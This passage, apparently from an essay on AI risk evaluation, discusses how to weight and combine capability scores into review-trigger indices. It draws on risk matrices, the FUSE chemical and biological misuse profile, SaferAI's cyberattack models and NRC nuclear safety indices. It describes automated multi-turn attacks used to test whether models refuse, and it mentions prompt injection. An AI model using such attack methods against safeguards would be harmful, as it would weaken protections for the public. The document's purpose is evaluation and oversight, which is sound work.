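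Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this effect in Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires, and risks in the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. But every infection in a higher category carried a larger risk than those below it. The reversal appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections generated from a curve fitted to the real data. They concluded that the problem had limited practical scope in this case, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

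Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, discusses 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. This is hard to do for AI because estimates of the probability of catastrophic harm are still unreliable. A developer can at least avoid the RPN's mistake, which here would be numbering its capability levels from 1 to 4 and multiplying them. Multiplying percentages of completed tasks is easier to justify, because 40% is twice as many tasks as 20%, although it may not be twice the danger.

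### The case for a profile

Another option is to leave the components separate. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *FUSE*, using a test of twelve commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. They divide misuse into three stages. An attacker without expertise must obtain hazardous knowledge, get past the model's refusals, and receive instructions specific enough to act on.

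To measure knowledge, Jin and colleagues gave each model 3,773 multiple-choice questions and estimated its ability with item response theory, allowing for a 25% chance of guessing correctly. For defence, an automated attacker made five increasingly insistent requests in each of 298 scenarios, adapting them to the model's replies. GPT-4o-mini scored how well the defence held, from 0 to 100. For harm, they asked 200 open-ended questions and recorded how often each model gave no compliant answer. GPT-4o-mini also scored how usable the compliant answers were, from 0 to 100.

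The results form a profile with separate entries for knowledge, defence and harm, and the harm entry contains both the rate of non-compliance and the severity of the answers. Jin and colleagues refuse to add the entries together. Knowledge is in log-odds, defence is a sum of rubric points and non-compliance is a proportion, so the total would be meaningless. Three of the twelve models show how the entries diverge:

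| Model | Knowledge | Defence | No compliant answer | Severity of compliant answers | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.37 | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.63 | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −3.07 | 65.3 | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 |

The last column is a composite that Jin and colleagues calculate but keep out of the profile. It multiplies the share of questions a model answers by the severity of its answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-3.5-Turbo get almost the same result, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro answers fewer questions and its answers are more dangerous. A developer would want to know which situation it faced, because stronger refusals would help with one and less usable answers with the other.

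Across all twelve models, the rank correlations between knowledge, defence and severity ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, so combining the three into a single number loses more information than it would if the correlations were close to 1. But twelve models are too few to be confident about this. The 95% interval for the correlation between defence and severity runs from −0.28 to 0.78, which is consistent with no relationship or a strong one. Individual cases are more persuasive evidence. For example, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost identical knowledge scores, but their defence scores are 30 points apart.

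The entries themselves also contain errors. Three human experts scored 50 of the defence dialogues and 50 of the harmful answers, and they agreed closely (0.91 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). The AI judge ranked the items in a broadly similar order to the experts, with correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. But its scores averaged 23.8 points higher than theirs for defence and 18.4 points higher for harm.

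The judge's bias varied, so it wouldn't cancel out when a developer compares two models. Its defence score was typically 3.5 points above the experts' for dialogues that most of them considered safe, but 46 points above for those they considered unsafe. If the experts' score for a model's defence fell from 90 to 30, the judge's score might only fall from about 94 to 76. The judge also seemed to favour some models. It scored the severity of answers from GPT models 7.9 points above the average of five other AI judges, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other families. The twelve models' severity scores span only 8.6 points. Reporting the entries separately doesn't correct these biases, but it makes it easier to see which entry a bad judge has affected.

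### Why someone has to combine them anyway

With a profile, whoever reads it still has to decide whether to review model B. Anyone who decides against a review has judged that B's one large gain doesn't matter enough, and so has combined the components in their head. If a colleague makes the opposite decision about a similar model a month later, nobody can tell whether the models differed or the two people weighed the components differently.

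A formula lets readers inspect that judgment. They can calculate that the equal-weight average gives A and B the same score, object to it and propose another rule. For example, the expected-harm formula in FUSE treats an empty reply as safe, which is partly why Claude Opus 4.8 looks safer than GPT-3.5-Turbo, at 63.9 against 69.6. Most of the answers that Claude Opus 4.8 withheld were empty replies, probably because of a filter outside the model. When Jin and colleagues counted only explicit refusals as safe, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose to 77.2 and the order reversed.

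The objection about units is weaker than it first appears, because normalisation can put the entries on one scale, leaving disagreement about how much each should count. A profile also involves plenty of aggregation, and its builders still have to decide how far to combine scores. Each defence score in FUSE is the sum of four equally weighted rubric components, averaged over 298 scenarios. Claude Opus 4's defence score of 89.9 combines 97.0 in biology with 82.0 in chemistry, so a single entry in a profile can hide a weakness.

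A better argument against a single score is that people tend to repeat it without its components, and a public formula only helps those who check it. A developer can reduce this problem by always publishing the profile with the index. To trigger reviews, it can also apply an aggregation rule to the changes in component scores instead of the scores themselves. Between A and B, the maximum score falls from 60 to 50, but the largest rise in any component is 25 points. The single-component override works this way, and an outsider with both profiles could check whether the developer had followed it.

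## Setting weights and defending them when they are uncertain

A single-component override needs no weights because it applies to one component at a time. An index does need them, and they can determine whether model B gets a review. With equal weights, the index stays at 35. Suppose the developer instead gives finding flaws a weight of 0.1, building exploits 0.2, moving through a network 0.5 and avoiding detection 0.2. The change from A to B is then:

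(0.1 × −10) + (0.2 × −5) + (0.5 × 25) + (0.2 × −10) = 8.5

The 5-point trigger now fires, although the test results are the same. A developer who wanted to avoid the review could go back to equal weights, so the weights need a justification that other people can examine.

The weights matter this much only because B improved on one component and got worse on three. If B had improved on all four, the index would have risen under any set of positive weights, though not always by 5 points.

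### Equal weights

Giving every component the same weight has a surprisingly good record. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of predicting an outcome from a handful of scores. In one study, judges predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. The correlation was 0.60 for an equally weighted sum of the ten measures, and 0.57 for a sum using weights fitted to some of the students and tested on others.

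Equal weights beat the average judge in all five studies that Dawes tabulates. Fitted weights beat equal weights only in the study with plentiful data, which used eleven scores to predict the diagnoses of 861 psychiatric patients. Predictions from fitted weights had a correlation of 0.46 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.34 for equal weights. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per variable before they reliably beat equal ones.

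Equal weights do well because moderately different weights tend to put cases in a similar order. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Equal weights do well only if the scores are on a comparable scale, a higher score always means more of the outcome, and the scores are not negatively correlated.

Equal weights are therefore a sensible default for a developer who has little data and no agreement among experts. But Dawes's results are about ranking many cases, whereas a change trigger compares one new model with one old one. Two sets of weights can rank most pairs of models the same way and still rank A and B differently, whose components moved in opposite directions.

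Dawes also describes a policy dispute that equal weights helped settle. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, but opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and they named three aims (stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders). The researchers then asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each aim. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the aims equally. The highest-scoring bullet stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it.

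The two safety aims were almost perfectly correlated, so "equal" weights in effect gave safety two-thirds of the total. All but eight bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight. The researchers' more transferable idea was to separate two questions, asking policymakers what matters and ballistics experts how each bullet performs.

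### Asking experts

The simplest way to get weights from experts is budget allocation, in which each expert divides 100 tokens among the components by importance. But "importance" is vague. An expert might give 40 tokens to finding flaws because every attack on the list starts there, without believing that ten more points on that test would help an attacker much.

In swing weighting, experts answer a more precise question. They imagine a model that scores 0 on every component and choose the component they would least like to see jump to 100. They give that jump 100 points and rate the other jumps against it. Suppose our developer's panel gives 100 points to moving through a network, 40 to building exploits, 40 to avoiding detection and 20 to finding flaws. Dividing each by the total of 200 gives 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the weights that produced the rise of 8.5. These weights depend on how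 each scale is defined, because the experts are rating jumps from 0 to 100. If the developer changes the network scale so that what used to score 50 now scores 100, the panel has to answer again.

In pairwise comparison, experts take two components at a time and say how many times as much one matters as the other. Four components form six pairs, which is more than the minimum needed to set the weights, and the extra answers reveal inconsistencies. If an expert says that moving through a network matters 2.5 times as much as building exploits, and that building exploits matters twice as much as finding flaws, then moving through a network should matter five times as much as finding flaws. An expert who instead answers "three times" has given inconsistent answers and has reason to reconsider them, although consistent answers can also be wrong. The best-known version of the method, the analytic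 hierarchy process, calculates the weights that best fit all the answers.

Some panels can agree on an order but not on numbers. Rank-order weights turn the order into numbers by averaging all the sets of weights that are consistent with it. With n components, the one in position k gets:

Weight = (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n) / n

For four components, this gives weights of 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. The method suits a panel that is confident about the order but has no view on the size of the gaps.

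These procedures treat every expert as equally reliable unless the organiser decides otherwise. The risk analyst Roger Cooke's method tests the experts first. The organiser asks each expert for a range of plausible answers to questions whose true answers the organiser already knows. Experts score well if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they claimed and are narrow enough to be informative. The organiser then gives more weight to the judgements of experts who scored well. These weights apply to the experts, not to the components of the index. An AI developer could base the test questions on its own unpublished results, such as how many steps of a simulated attack a named model completed. It would still have to assume that experts who are good at predicting simulation results are also good at judging harm.

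The developer could also infer weights from experts' decisions by showing them perhaps 80 invented profiles, asking how urgently each needs a review, and finding the weights that best reproduce their answers. In Dawes's five studies, formulas built from judges' decisions this way predicted outcomes better than the judges did, probably because a formula applies the same policy every time. Dawes explains that people are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it. However, equal weights predicted outcomes better than these formulas in all five studies.

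### Fitting weights to data

Statistical weights come from the pattern of scores alone, so they need no data on harm. The usual method, principal component analysis, chooses the weights that make the index vary as much as possible between the things it ranks. It works best for combining several tests of the same skill into one component, where the shared variation probably reflects the skill. It is a poor way to weight different skills, because a component that moves separately from the others tends to get a low weight even though it may be the one that needs attention. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) adds that the resulting weights are hard to interpret or explain, and gives the example of an index of market regulation that dropped the method for a simpler one.

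Weights fitted to outcomes are the most convincing where the data exist. The analyst collects many cases in which both the scores and the harm are known, then finds the weights that best predict the harm. Road-haulage regulators have data on enough crashes to try this when they set severity weights for violations. By Dawes's rule of thumb, a four-component index for AI models would need 60 to 80 such cases.

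AI developers have no comparable data for severe harm, and even the data on ordinary cybercrime are incomplete because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. A developer could use success in complete simulated attacks as a substitute outcome, but those are the expensive tests that an index is meant to reduce. The weights would also reflect what helps a model succeed in the simulator, which may differ from what helps in a real attack.

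### Deriving weights from a risk model

A risk model is a formula for expected harm. We can use it to set each component's weight to the change in expected harm when that component's score rises by one point. Nuclear regulators can use models of reactor accidents in this way.

In the earlier example, the spy's chance of success is the product of all four scores. Raising model A's score for finding flaws from 60 to 61 increases that chance by 1.7%, while raising its score for moving through a network from 20 to 21 increases it by 5%. Each weight is therefore proportional to 1 divided by the score, which gives 0.12, 0.18, 0.35 and 0.35 in the usual order. The ransomware gang doesn't care about detection, so its weights are 0.18, 0.27, 0.55 and 0. From model A to model B, the index rises by 3.2 with the spy's weights and by 10.5 with the gang's, so a 5-point trigger would fire only if the developer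 used the gang's weights.

These weights are reliable only for small changes. Here the weighted sum rises, but the spy's actual chance of success falls from 0.96% to 0.79%, because halving the score for avoiding detection lowers that chance more than the weights at A imply. A developer with a trustworthy risk model should calculate the harm directly and use the weighted sum only as an approximation.

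The method needs no record of past AI disasters, which makes it attractive, but someone has to supply the numbers in the model. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has made the most detailed attempt for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Each estimates the expected annual damage in dollars by multiplying four factors:

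Expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and estimate the chance of completing each step given success at the previous one. They multiply these chances to get the attack's overall chance of success. They first use incident data and expert review to set a baseline for attackers without useful AI, then estimate how each factor changes once an AI model can solve tasks of a given difficulty on one of two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

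#### How SaferAI got its estimates

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine worked on a single scenario, in which a criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of task difficulty, so each expert had up to 50 quantities to estimate. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and gave a second set of estimates. Murray and colleagues say such a process takes weeks or months.

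For the other eight scenarios, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of human experts, prompting it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

To combine the estimates, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution. Every expert is equally likely to be picked, so the experts have equal weights, unlike in Cooke's method. Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their guesses were further from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. But this check only compares experts with each other, so it can't reveal an error the whole group shares.

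#### How wide the estimates are

In the ransomware scenario, a minority of very high estimates of total damage pulled the human experts' average above the middle half of their estimates. The spread grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The human experts also expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

The two groups disagreed mostly about quantities, such as the number of attackers, where the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%.

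If nobody knows whether a successful attack costs $1 million or $10 million, the estimate of total damage is uncertain by a factor of ten, but the relative value of the steps within the attack may not change at all. A weight for moving through a network could therefore be better founded than the dollar figure it came from. Uncertain quantities matter more when a developer combines scenarios, because they determine how much a ransomware scenario counts relative to an espionage scenario.

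Murray and colleagues also calculated how much each step contributed to the rise in attackers' chance of success. In a model that multiplies its factors, a factor's contribution is the logarithm of its increase, so a step that becomes four times as likely to succeed contributes twice as much as one that becomes twice as likely. Five tactics stood out, including lateral movement, the standard name for moving through a network. This only weakly supports giving that component a large weight, because the pattern varied between scenarios and most of the underlying numbers came from the simulated experts. The contributions also measure how much AI is expected to help with each step, whereas a weight measures how much a given amount of help matters.

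Some results look like artefacts of the method. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, current AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. This was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average.

Murray and colleagues link each factor to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench, which mostly test skills such as finding and exploiting flaws. If B improved only at moving through a network, and its results on these benchmarks didn't rise, the risk estimate wouldn't rise either.

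Murray and colleagues say that no objectively verifiable data link benchmark scores to changes in these factors, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models can help with relative judgments, such as which risks to prioritise. Setting provisional weights for a review trigger seems to me closer to that use than to setting a limit on acceptable damage.

A commenter on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* asked whether such detailed modelling gives better estimates than describing a model to experts and asking them for the annual damage. The commenter also pointed out that a very profitable attack would attract more attackers, and that heavy losses would push defenders to improve. Krys, a SaferAI researcher, agreed that the risk models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static, but doubted that a coarser question would give better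 estimates. Dawes found that people combine information badly, which favours the detailed approach, provided its formula for combining the information is roughly right.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study of self-spreading malware, also converts capability evaluations into risk estimates. Its median estimate of expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The paper also warns that its sample is small and its evidence fragmentary.

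### A weight is not a component's influence

Weights set how much of a gain on one component offsets a loss on another. If moving through a network has a weight of 0.5 and finding flaws has 0.1, a one-point gain on the first offsets a five-point loss on the second. A component's influence on the index also depends on how much its scores vary and whether they correlate with other components' scores. A weight of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that a component determines a quarter of the result, although people tend to read it that way.

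Suppose that, from one model to the next, scores for building exploits typically change by 15 points (as a standard deviation) and scores for the other three components by 5, with no correlation between them. All four weights are 0.25. A component's share of the variance in the index is then its squared weight times its variance, divided by the total for all four. The weights cancel because they are equal, so the share for building exploits is:

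15² / (15² + 5² + 5² + 5²) = 225 / 300 = 75%

The score for building exploits has a quarter of the weight but three-quarters of the influence, so it would trigger most of the reviews. Weights of 0.1 for building exploits and 0.3 for each of the others would give every score equal influence. Whether that is desirable depends on why the scores vary. The large swings in the exploit score may be noise, or models may really be changing fastest at that skill.

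Correlation has a similar effect. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work, all with the same variance. Teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications. Publications then explain 23% of the variance in the total, while teaching and administration each explain 66%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because teaching and administration are correlated.) By this measure, teaching counts almost three times as much as publications despite having the same weight.

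Paruolo and colleagues measure a component's influence by how much the variance of the index would shrink, on average, if that component were held fixed. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 0.11 for school enrolment to 0.33 for income and life expectancy, but fixing any one of the four components would have reduced the variance by roughly 80%. The components were so closely correlated that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In a sustainability index, two groups of indicators had the same weight, but fixing one would have reduced the variance by about two-thirds and fixing the other by less than a tenth, because some groups were negatively correlated.

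Changing the weights doesn't always give each component its intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would do this in five indices. In four of them, at least one weight would have had to be negative.

An AI index may usually behave like the Human Development Index, since new models tend to improve at most things together. The choice of weights would then seem unimportant for years, until a model like B arrived. A developer can check for this by calculating how much each component influenced the index across past pairs of models, and by testing the weights on invented pairs whose components move in opposite directions.

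### Testing the weights on models A and B

The methods above give our developer several sets of weights:

| Source of weights | Flaws | Exploits | Network | Detection | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Swing weighting | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | +8.5 |
| Rank order (network, exploits, flaws, detection) | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.06 | +9.6 |
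| Risk model, spy | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.35 | +3.2 |
| Risk model, ransomware gang | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0 | +10.5 |

Three of the five would trigger a review. But this is a small and rather arbitrary selection, and a sensitivity analysis can cover every possible set. Imagine cutting a stick of length 1 at three random places and using the four pieces as weights, so that every set of positive weights is equally likely. Because only one component rose, the share of weightings under which the index rises by at least t points has a simple formula, for any t from 0 to 25:

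Share = (25 − t)³ / (35 × 30 × 35)

The numbers in the denominator are the differences between the network's change of +25 and the other three changes of −10, −5 and −10. With t = 0, the index rises under 42.5% of weightings. With t = 5, it rises enough to trigger a review under 21.8% of weightings and falls by 5 or more under another 26.5%.

Any claim that the index shows B to be safer or more dangerous therefore depends heavily on the weights. But treating every set of weights as equally likely is unrealistic, since some sets put nearly all the weight on avoiding detection. Even limited expert knowledge narrows the range considerably. If the panel agrees only that moving through a network deserves the largest weight, the share of sets that trigger a review rises from 21.8% to about 81%. If it agrees on the full order in the table, the share is about 86%, and the index doesn't fall under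 any weighting that follows that order.

The panel's time is therefore better spent deciding whether moving through a network ranks first than whether its weight should be 0.50 or 0.55. If the other three components share the remaining weight equally, B triggers a review once the weight on moving through a network reaches 0.4.

### A record that outsiders can check

A developer can't prove that its weights are correct, but it can record where they came from and how much depends on them. Here is what the record might look like for the swing weights, with invented reasons:

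| Component | Weight | Plausible range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 0.1 | 0.05–0.25 | Panel: attackers can often reuse known flaws |
| Building exploits | 0.2 | 0.10–0.30 | Panel: working exploits are for sale, but expensive |
| Moving through a network | 0.5 | 0.30–0.60 | Panel: unskilled intruders usually get stuck here |
| Avoiding detection | 0.2 | 0.10–0.30 | Panel: essential for spies, less so for ransomware |

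The record should also give the share of weightings that change the decision. Of the sets of weights within these ranges, about 72% trigger a review of B. The index rises under every set, by 1.25 to 12.25 points. Since a missed change is worse than an unnecessary review, a developer could reasonably order a review even if a much smaller share triggered one.

The record should also include any dissent over the weights and its effect on the index, so that readers who share the dissenting view can see whether it would change the outcome. Suppose one panel member thinks stealth matters most and would swap the weights for moving through a network and avoiding detection. That swap would lower the index by 2 points, and B would pass.

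Finally, the record should include the date the developer fixed the weights, to show that it did so before seeing B's results, and the date the panel will reconsider them. The panel should reconsider them because attackers and defences change, and a new test or scale can make an old weight meaningless.

Published scores often come with much less support for their weights. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a tool that scores threats to AI systems connected to outside software through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The score combines severity (weight 0.35), the attack's success rate (0.30), how long its effects persist (0.20) and how easy it is to carry out (0.15). The tool then multiplies the result by 1.20 for attacks that manipulate the model's reasoning, and by smaller multipliers for two other types.

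Shen and colleagues say that they adapted the formula from DREAD, an older method for rating software threats, and that users can change the weights or replace the formula. They don't explain how they chose the default numbers, and they don't test other values. Their evaluation checks whether the tool classifies one known incident correctly, not whether the scores are right.

The paper's worked example shows why a sensitivity test would help. A direct prompt injection, in which an attacker types malicious instructions to the model, scores 8.55 out of 10 before the multiplier, which is "High". Multiplying by 1.20 takes the score past the maximum, so the tool caps it at 10, which is "Critical". Only about 19% of all possible weightings would make this threat Critical without the multiplier, but all of them do with it. The final label for this threat therefore depends on the multiplier and not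 on the four weights, and the paper gives no derivation for the multiplier's value.

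## Nuclear power: indices weighted by accident models

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used indices whose weights come from detailed models of how a reactor accident could happen. These indices are a good test of how useful an index can be when its builders can justify every weight.

### From an accident model to a weight

Engineers build these models using probabilistic risk assessment. They start with an initiating event, something that disrupts a plant's normal operation, such as losing power from the outside grid. Then they trace the ways safety systems and operators could succeed or fail, and estimate the probability of each. Adding up the frequencies of the sequences that end with damaged nuclear fuel gives the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per year of running a reactor.

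Here is a simplified sequence with invented probabilities. A reactor loses grid power once in 28 years (0.036 times a year). Its emergency generators fail one time in 500, and when they do, operators fail to restore power in time in one case out of 20. The contribution to core damage frequency is:

0.036 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0000036, or 3.6 accidents per million reactor-years

Birnbaum importance measures how much the core damage frequency changes when one event becomes more frequent. The NRC calculates the core damage frequency as if the event happened once a year, then as if it never happened, and takes the difference. For an initiating event, this difference is the chance that the event leads to core damage, which in this example is 0.002 × 0.05, or 100 per million.

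### The Baseline Risk Index

In 2001, NRC set up a programme to monitor safety across the whole US nuclear industry. At first it counted things like emergency shutdowns, but some shutdowns are far more dangerous than others, so staff couldn't tell whether an increase mattered. NRC's *Baseline Risk Index for Initiating Events*, published in 2007, proposed weighting each type of event by its Birnbaum importance. The index covers ten types of event at pressurised-water reactors and nine at boiling-water reactors, the two designs in US plants. These are six of the ten, with their weights for pressurised-water reactors:

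| Event | Expected per year | Limit | Weight (core damage per million events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General transient (an unplanned shutdown without special complications) | 46.6 | 59 | 0.8 |
| Very small coolant leak | 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Loss of offsite power | 3.3 | 8 | 112 |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 0.2 | 2 | 389 |
| Stuck-open relief valve | 0.2 | 2 | 714 |
| Loss of a vital DC bus (part of the plant's direct-current supply) | 0.1 | 2 | 939 |

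The counts for leaks, offsite power and DC buses cover all 103 reactors then running, and the others cover the 69 pressurised-water reactors. Losing a DC bus is weighted almost 1,200 times as heavily as a general transient. Few expert panels asked to divide 100 tokens would spread their weights that widely.

The index adds up each weight multiplied by the event's departure from its baseline frequency:

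Index = B₁ × (current₁ − baseline₁) + B₂ × (current₂ − baseline₂) + …

Here B is the Birnbaum importance. NRC calculates the index for each of the two reactor designs and then averages the results, weighted by the number of reactors of each design. Zero means the industry is performing as it did in the baseline years, and a positive number is the estimated increase in core damage frequency for an average reactor.

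A weighted sum suits these components because they are separate starting points for an accident, unlike the four skills of models A and B, which are steps in one attack. In an AI index built like NRC's, the components would be whole attack routes, and each route's weight would reflect the chance of completing all its steps.

NRC took the weights from its own risk models of all 103 reactors but left out their uncertainty, partly because it was hard to quantify. Preliminary work suggested that this uncertainty made little difference to large increases in the index. The index covers only about 60% of the core damage frequency from accidents that begin inside the plant. The rest comes from events such as large pipe breaks, which are so rare that NRC would not expect to see one in a plant's lifetime. NRC left these events out of the index because a yearly count would nearly always be zero, but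 listed them in its report. The earlier indicators of initiating events covered less than 20% of the same core damage frequency.

### Limits on single events and a threshold for the total

NRC attached two kinds of trigger to these data. The first is a limit on the yearly count of each type of event, which works like a single-component override. NRC sets each limit so that the count has about a 5% chance of reaching it if the underlying frequency hasn't changed. If a count reaches its limit, staff investigate the cause. The second is a level threshold for the whole index, set at 10 per million reactor-years. If the index reaches this threshold, NRC reports the result and its response to Congress.

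Two hypothetical cases from NRC's report show why it wanted both. In the first, four pressurised-water reactors have very small coolant leaks in the same year. The limit is two, so staff would investigate. To calculate the index, NRC blends the year's count with the baseline so that one bad year for a rare event doesn't dominate:

Current frequency = (0.5 + events) / (0.5 / baseline + reactor-years)

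The baseline is 0.00155 leaks per reactor-year, and these reactors together run for about 62.1 reactor-years each year. The current frequency is therefore 4.5 / (322.6 + 62.1) = 0.0117. The increase of about 0.010, multiplied by a weight of 0.8 per million, adds only 0.008 per million to the result for pressurised-water reactors. Staff would tell Congress that leaks had risen above their baseline but that the change was not significant for risk.

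In the second case, two boiling-water reactors and three pressurised-water reactors lose a vital DC bus. These five losses also exceed a limit of two. NRC's report gives an industry-wide increase of 3.0 per million, although its figures fit three boiling-water and two pressurised-water reactors. With the counts as stated, the formula gives 4.1. Either result is hundreds of times the effect of the four leaks, but still below 10.

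An expert panel chose the threshold of 10 to be consistent with NRC's other programmes. NRC already reported an event at a single plant to Congress if it had at least a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to core damage. Averaged over about 100 plants, that chance is 10 per million.

This was a very high threshold for an industry-wide average. NRC's simulations showed that if every type of event became twice as frequent, the index would have only a 10% chance of reaching 10 in a given year. A threshold of 5 would have caught the same deterioration more than 60% of the time, with less than a 2% chance of a false alarm in a normal year. NRC's report suggested that staff could use a lower value internally as an early warning.

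### What happened when the limits were passed

On 14 August 2003, a widespread blackout cut offsite power to eight running reactors. Four more losses brought the year's total to 12, above the limit of eight. The NRC later calculated what the index would have been that year. The result for boiling-water reactors alone was slightly above 10 per million, but the threshold applied only to the industry average, which was well below it.

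A similar case arose after NRC began using the index in 2008. Leeds (2012), in *Fiscal Year 2011 Results of the Industry Trends Program*, reported seven losses of offsite power. Tornadoes and high winds caused five at two sites, and an earthquake caused the other two at a third. Seven would not have reached the original limit of eight, but NRC had since lowered the limit by counting the 2003 blackout as a single event. The index was only 0.3 per million.

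Offsetting explains much of the difference. With the weights published in 2007, seven losses split between the reactor designs as they were that year would alone add about 2.6 per million. Other types of event must have been rarer than in the baseline years, which offset almost nine-tenths of that increase. Offsetting is reasonable for judging whether total risk has risen, because the weights put every event in the same unit. But it would have hidden a problem with power supplies if the NRC had looked only at the total.

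NRC staff concluded that the losses were outside the operators' control and did not indicate worse performance. The limit also assumes independent events, whereas these seven came from three occurrences. Both points are fair, but a tornado that cuts the power can endanger a reactor as much as poor maintenance can. Staff therefore passed the information to colleagues updating the rule on station blackouts.

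The same programme produced a false alarm because of its reference period. Dean (2016), in *Fiscal Year 2015 Results of the Industry Trends Program*, found a statistically significant rise in safety system failures over ten years, although the rate had been roughly flat for the last six. The ten-year window began with 2006 to 2009, the years with the lowest rates in the indicator's 28-year history. Staff decided that the trend needed no general action.

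An old baseline can cause the opposite problem. The index still used baselines from around 1998 to 2002, when reactors lost their main feedwater supply about 0.096 times per reactor-year. By 2015 the rate was 0.032, so it could have almost tripled before the index's feedwater component rose above zero. Dean acknowledged that the baseline periods might no longer be relevant if the industry's performance changed.

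Results could also arrive late. Sixteen months after fiscal year 2011 ended, Leeds (2013) told the commissioners in *Industry Trends Indicator Exceeded in Fiscal Year 2011* that a separate count of significant events had passed its limit that year.

NRC closed the programme in 2016. According to NRC's *Industry Trends*, the programme's findings had never led to regulatory action, and any bad trend would either become obvious or show up in NRC's other work. The programme's last annual budget was $535,000 and half a full-time post.

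The index had few chances to start an additional review because inspectors already examined rare events individually, and the high threshold reduced those chances further. This record therefore doesn't show that the weights were wrong. An AI developer that lacks the resources to run a full threat simulation on every model may get more from an index, but only if it sets the threshold low enough to send some models for review.

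### The Mitigating Systems Performance Index

NRC's second index, the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI), covers the systems that protect a reactor once something has gone wrong. The index, which NRC introduced in 2006, scores five systems at each plant: emergency power, high-pressure injection, heat removal, residual heat removal and cooling water. NRC scores each system separately, so a good emergency generator can't compensate for a bad cooling pump.

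The MSPI replaced indicators in which NRC staff had found several faults. The old indicators used the time a system was out of service as a substitute for how likely it was to fail. They applied the same thresholds to all plants regardless of differences in risk. They could also count a failure twice, because a fault in a support system could make the systems that relied on it unavailable too.

The new index has two terms:

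MSPI = unavailability index + unreliability index

The unavailability index measures the extra risk from equipment being out of service, for example during maintenance. The unreliability index measures the extra risk from equipment failing when needed. For each component, the calculation subtracts the industry baseline from the estimated chance of failure and multiplies the difference by the component's Birnbaum importance. Like the Baseline Risk Index, it combines the plant's own failure data with prior data, because a pump may run for years without failing. NRC training material describes the result for unavailability as approximately the increase in core damage frequency.

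Suppose a pump has an importance of 100 per million reactor-years, meaning that the core damage frequency would be that much higher if the pump were certain to fail than if it were certain to work. If its chance of failure rises from 1% to 3%, the index rises by 2 per million. If a second pump has an importance of only 1, the index rises by less than 1 per million even if that pump fails every time, so an operator could neglect it for years with little effect on the index.

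The NRC therefore added a separate performance limit, which applies when a component fails too often, even if the weighted index has barely changed. Repeated failures may reveal poor maintenance that will eventually affect more important equipment, and a risk model of the plant as it is today can't capture that. NEI's *Methodologies for Computing the Unavailability Index, the Unreliability Index* (2005), draft guidance from the industry's trade body, treats these component limits as a third calculation alongside the two indices.

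The index has a rule that makes it more sensitive to repeated minor failures. Its designers also worried that a single failure of an important component could push a score over a threshold by bad luck, so they added a "frontstop", which prevents one failure from changing a system's rating when everything else is at its baseline.

The ratings are colours, and each determines how closely NRC inspects the plant:

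| Colour | What NRC does |
|---|---|
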